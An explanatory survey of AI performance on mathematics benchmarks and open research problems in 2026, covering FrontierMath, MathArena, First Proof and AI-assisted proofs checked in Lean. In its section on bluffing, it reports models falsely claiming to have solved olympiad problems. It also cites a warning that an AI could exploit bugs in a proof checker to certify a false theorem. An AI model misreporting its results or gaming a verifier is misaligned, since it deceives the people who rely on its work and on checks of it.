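The errors in FrontierMath made the models look considerably weaker than they were. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 38%. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier, so at most 31 were sound from the start. If every error had caused the grading program to reject correct answers, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved at least 58% of the sound problems. The order of the models was more reliable because they were all graded against the same wrong answers. Backlist's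 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, records that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings largely unchanged.

### Tier 4 after the corrections

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | Corrected |
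| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 75% reflects both better models and better answer keys, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Testing conditions also varied. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI describes testing GPT-5 Pro by hand on a website where the model could search the web.

The 98% score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the benchmark as saturated. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the score is consistent with 40 correct answers, and a perfect model would solve only one more.

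Epoch AI also declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, but for a different reason. According to henry, at least one model had by then solved each problem. After GPT-5.4's tests in March, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, written by Jay Pantone of Marquette University.

Some earlier solutions had avoided the work that the problem writers intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Using existing papers is a fair way to do research, but it made the problem easier than its rating. Pantone, who had seen earlier models look for numerical shortcuts, found GPT-6 Astra's solution to his problem fairly close to his own.

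### Questions from last month's papers

MathArena's replacements for its competitions draw on new research papers. One is ArXivMath, a set of final-answer questions. MathArena normally releases a new edition every month and retires each one after three months, but it didn't release the July 2026 edition because it lacked the money.

At first, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 200 questions a month from the abstracts of new papers, and about 30 passed automatic checks and human review. Models improved so quickly that the team changed the method in August 2026 to favour open questions and conjectures that a recent paper had settled. GPT-6 Astra now reads the abstracts and rejects about 95% of the papers. It then reads the rest in full, extracts a question from each suitable paper, and checks that the question is complete and does not reveal the answer. A person makes the final selection. Each edition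 takes about $100 of computing and a day of human work.

One August question is about harmonic functions, which can describe the steady temperature inside a solid. The task is to find how much of a ball's surface can have both a temperature of zero and no change of temperature in any direction, if the temperature is nonzero somewhere in the ball. Of the 57 questions in that edition, 25 came from papers that had resolved an open problem.

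| Model | ArXivMath, August | September | October | ArXivLean, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% | 17.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol has little room to improve even on the harder questions, though they still separate it from the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Language models wrote the questions, which could favour some models over others. But across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath correlated at 0.95 with scores on the human-written problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

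ArXivLean, which appears every three months, requires a proof in Lean. In one problem, the model has to prove that there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal spheres in 12 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

The best model on ArXivLean proved 25 of 53 statements, or 47.2%. With so few statements, the standard error is about 7 points, so the order of the top three models is uncertain. Scores also depend on which statements the team chooses. A reviewer keeps only those with proofs that someone could reasonably write in Lean, and without this step models score close to zero. The team plans to relax this rule, which would lower scores even if the models stayed the same.

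Long proofs in ordinary language also remained difficult for the models of mid-2026. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 398 theorems about algorithms from 138 new papers and gave models the earlier work that the papers cited. GPT-5.6 Sol, with ten rounds of criticism and revision, proved 23.6% of them in at least one of five runs. GPT-5.5 reached 25.4% with a procedure for planning its proofs. GPT-5.5 also judged every proof, including its own, three times, and a proof counted if it passed at least twice. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all of them correct, but the check did not measure how many valid proofs GPT-5.5 rejected as a judge. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra.

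The top overall score on MathArena rose from under 20% to 80.6% in about a year. This score is an average over MathArena's three current benchmarks, which include BrokenArXiv and ArXivLean. The formula for p fills in results for questions that a model has not attempted. The average counts every question equally, and ArXivLean supplies only 53 of the 373. If the three benchmarks counted equally, GPT-6.1 Sol would score about 71%.

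### Choosing the problems that models fail

To build Apex in August 2025, the MathArena team gave candidate problems from that year's competitions to Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5. Each model had four attempts at each problem. The 12 problems that no model solved in any attempt became Apex, and 48 that at least one model missed at least once became the Apex Shortlist. The best scores have since reached 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

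The four models scored zero on Apex because the team selected problems that all four had failed to solve. Some of those failures were bad luck. If each model had a 10% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, there would still be a 19% chance that all 16 attempts failed. The same models would probably score slightly above zero on a second run. An equally good model that was not used to select the problems would also have an unfair advantage over them.

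Selecting problems this way exaggerates progress as well as weakness. Suppose a model solves 900 problems out of 1,000, and researchers make a benchmark from the 100 it missed. That model scores 0% on the benchmark. A later model that solves 950 of the original problems, including half of the 100, scores 50%, although it solves only 5 percentage points more of the full collection.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 important problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them. With one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Models' first scores on the original FrontierMath were similarly low, but mathematicians had already solved those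 problems.

Skeptical studies have often chosen questions that models were already known to find hard. Nezhurina and colleagues built their test around a problem about Alice's siblings for this reason, and Arkoudas reused at least one problem that ChatGPT had already failed. A low score on such a test is partly due to this selection, so it is a poor estimate of how often models fail at mathematics. The score is also likely to go out of date quickly, because developers work on known failures and the problems are often only slightly too hard for current models.

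Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing their questions before testing any model, or by reporting how many they tried and discarded. Davis and Aaronson chose theirs in advance. GPT-4 earned about half the points, which left room for other models to score higher or lower, so the problems were still useful when Davis tested o1-preview a year later.

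## Research mathematics, 2026

People already knew the answers to olympiad problems and to almost every benchmark question, so high scores left open whether language models could produce new mathematics. The claim that models cannot do this is the strongest of the claims about their limits, and one new theorem is enough to refute it. In 2026, models proved results that mathematicians had proved but not published, then solved problems that nobody had solved.

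### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, takes its problems from research. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submit problems whose solutions they have found but kept private. The organizers therefore know that a proof exists, and no model can have seen it in training.

A pilot round in February 2026 gave mixed results. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, using methods outsiders could not inspect. For the second round, in June, the organizers allowed only publicly available models and set stricter rules. OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part.

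ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University did best, with six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The scores are uncertain because the paid expert graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline.

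Howlett describes the models as good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques in new places. In one case, a model carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious. The models also produced a lot of "garbage", which people had to separate from the useful work.

The third round took place in October. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and about thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers now cost points, so a system did better to leave a problem blank than to bluff. These are some of the results that First Proof (2026) published:

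| System | Solved in June | Solved in October | Cost in June | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus system | 6 or 7 | 9 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 4 or 5 | 7 | $117 | $36 |
| System using the open model Kimi K3 | – | 0 | – | about $2,000 |

The problems changed between rounds, so the gains are approximate. By October, OpenAI's model, now GPT-6 Astra, cost about $5 per correct solution. The two additional solutions from the ETH Zurich and Aarhus system cost over $900 each.

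First Proof shows that models can find proofs they have not seen, but its problems are easier than open ones because each statement is already known to be provable and has a known proof of at most 12 pages.

### Open problems, May to September

In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported a large test on open problems in which every proof had to pass the Lean proof checker. The best system resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These success rates, 2.5% and 9%, are low, but nobody had solved any of the problems before.

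Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists three later announcements about more famous problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, this number is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

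On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that compute a point's new coordinates from its old ones by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if such a map multiplies all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, another map of this kind reverses it. A reader can check a counterexample with algebra alone, by multiplying out the formulas to confirm that the factor is constant and then confirming that two different points land in the same place.

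On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, singles out two, one of which was the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if shuffles of a large enough deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Gowers, a Fields medallist, judged from talks he had attended that finding a non-sofic group was among the most important open problems in group theory.

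The other problem is about colouring. Suppose someone draws a line between every two people at a party and gives each line one of k colours. With two colours, six people are enough to guarantee a triangle of a single colour, and with three colours, 17 are. The new result shows that the number of people needed grows faster than cᵏ for any fixed c. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

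In September, OpenAI turned to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and found that it can. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that mathematicians had been passing on rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

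### 372 problems in one release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Aaronson discussed the release in a blog post called "The Mathocalypse". Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the fullest figures. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Each took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

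The best-known result is about the Riemann hypothesis. A formula gives the approximate number of primes below x, and the hypothesis is that the error is never much more than √x. The model proved a weaker bound, about x^(7/8). For the primes below 10²⁴, of which there are about 1.8 × 10²², this bound allows an error of roughly 10²¹, compared with roughly 10¹² under the hypothesis.

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function's nontrivial zeros all have real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that the real part is always 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the edges of this strip, which narrow as the imaginary part grows. The model proved that no zeros in the strip have real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines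 long and uses mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended theorem.

Another result concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which x = 3 and y = 5 solve. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page proof extends this to solutions in fractions. It depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

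### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis. It also covered the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over the primes in a regular sequence, such as those that end in 7. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. There was no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The communities ran the proof checkers on that file, where malicious code in the original could not affect them. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

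In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and six checkers accepted this version too.

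People contributed much more to this proof than to most of the October results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### An exotic sphere

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates describe a position on it, and the four-dimensional sphere is the same kind of object with four coordinates.

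GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with y = x³. This function matches the number line with itself, one number to one number, and is continuous in both directions. But its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero, where its graph has a vertical tangent. The line still matches itself smoothly through another function, y = x. To refute the conjecture, the model therefore had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously and then rule out every smooth match.

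Mathematicians prove that two spaces do not match smoothly by showing that they differ in an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that do match. OpenAI released two such arguments, based on different invariants. Lean checked one of them for a single space, and one counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. Lean did not check the other results in OpenAI's six papers, including the existence of infinitely many such spaces.

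The other argument uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison is delighted to see them used but notes that Lean has not checked the argument, "so maybe it is nonsense!"

### Copying and bluffing

Contamination cannot explain the first proof of an open conjecture, because there was no earlier proof to copy. The main exception is a problem that seems open but that somebody already solved in a paper few people read.

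Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's description of contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model copies a published solution, and at the other, it invents everything in the proof. Many cases fall in between, including some closer to invention, where the model combines known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research.

Several of the October results seem close to that second end. The paper on the zeros of the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and mentioned the common view that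 mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Reusing known techniques is therefore not evidence against a result being new mathematics.

Bluffing was a more serious objection in 2025, when Davis and Marcus complained that models produced false claims to have solved olympiad problems. A confident tone can hide a missing step in ordinary language, but the same gap makes a proof written in Lean fail its check. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this check is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

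A bug in the program that checks a Lean proof can let a false proof through. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. He still bet that the Riemann proof would stand, and the checks published the next day addressed much of his concern. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

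Lean also checks only what is written in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. A successful check therefore supports the theorem but not necessarily the written proof. The Lean code can also state the wrong theorem, as Xena's post reports for some of OpenAI's results.

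Aaronson observed that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed. The three early withdrawals are by themselves weak evidence that certificates matter. About 58% of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so if certificates made no difference, all three withdrawals would have come from that group about 20% of the time (0.58³). Lean checks every step of a proof, which is a better reason to trust the certified results.

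Mathematicians' own proofs have the same weakness when they aren't checked in Lean. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### What the announcements leave out

According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, Tao also objected that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often without saying how much computing they used or how much people helped. These objections matter much more for estimating how often models succeed than for the claim that models cannot produce new mathematics at all, because one correct new theorem refutes that claim however many attempts failed.

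OpenAI's October release partly answers the first objection, since it gives the number of problems tried. But it includes the prompts for only ten of the results. The weaker Riemann result also did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more than three hours of computing. GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's fixed set.

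Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that skeptics can also no longer object that companies might be publicizing whichever famous problems happen to suit AI. He says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the test that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters did not expect a proof until 2035.

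Marcus, one of the most persistent critics, now accepts the result but disputes what people have concluded from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance and that the result does not mean artificial general intelligence has arrived. He also criticizes the proof's length and says nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

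Marcus's point about guidance fits Alpöge's own account. It does not apply to First Proof, which allowed no human input, or to the October results that came from a single prompt, though people still chose the problems. His complaint about length weakened three days later, when Sernau and colleagues published their shorter version. His objection has changed considerably since 2025, when he was criticizing proofs that were wrong.

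### Which problems suit the models

In an August post, Gowers doubted that models were better than all people at every part of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would already have produced many more results, given their speed. He noticed that their most famous successes were almost all counterexamples, including the non-sofic group and the Jacobian and unit distance results. He added that models could also find proofs of difficult statements, and he expected his post to soon be mainly of historical interest.

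He also warned that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some size N is the sum of three primes. A logician could call his N a counterexample to the statement that exceptions occur above every number. Nobody describes the result that way, because the hard part was proving the claim for every larger odd number, not finding N. The exotic sphere is a similar case, since it is a counterexample, but much of the work was proving that no smooth match exists.

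The pattern Gowers noticed weakened within two months. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros. Gowers had also noted the absence of a flood of results, and the October release was something like one. The model still failed on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, but nobody else had solved those problems either, so the failures don't show that people are better at them.

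### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas, which will probably take years. Torres reports that Tao ranks AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they are, and puts this one at the least digested end because it exists only in Lean.

Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein also lists what remains to be written up. People can therefore be confident the theorem is true without being able to say why.

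The theorems do not settle whether the models understand their proofs. Davis and Aaronson wrote in 2023 that even a perfect score on their questions would not show understanding. To use Sauer's trick in two distant fields, the model had to find where it applied, which is part of what people mean by understanding a technique. Another part is explaining the result to others, which the models did less well. In October, referees for First Proof found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Even the system that solved nine of the ten problems received negative average marks for its writing on a third of them.
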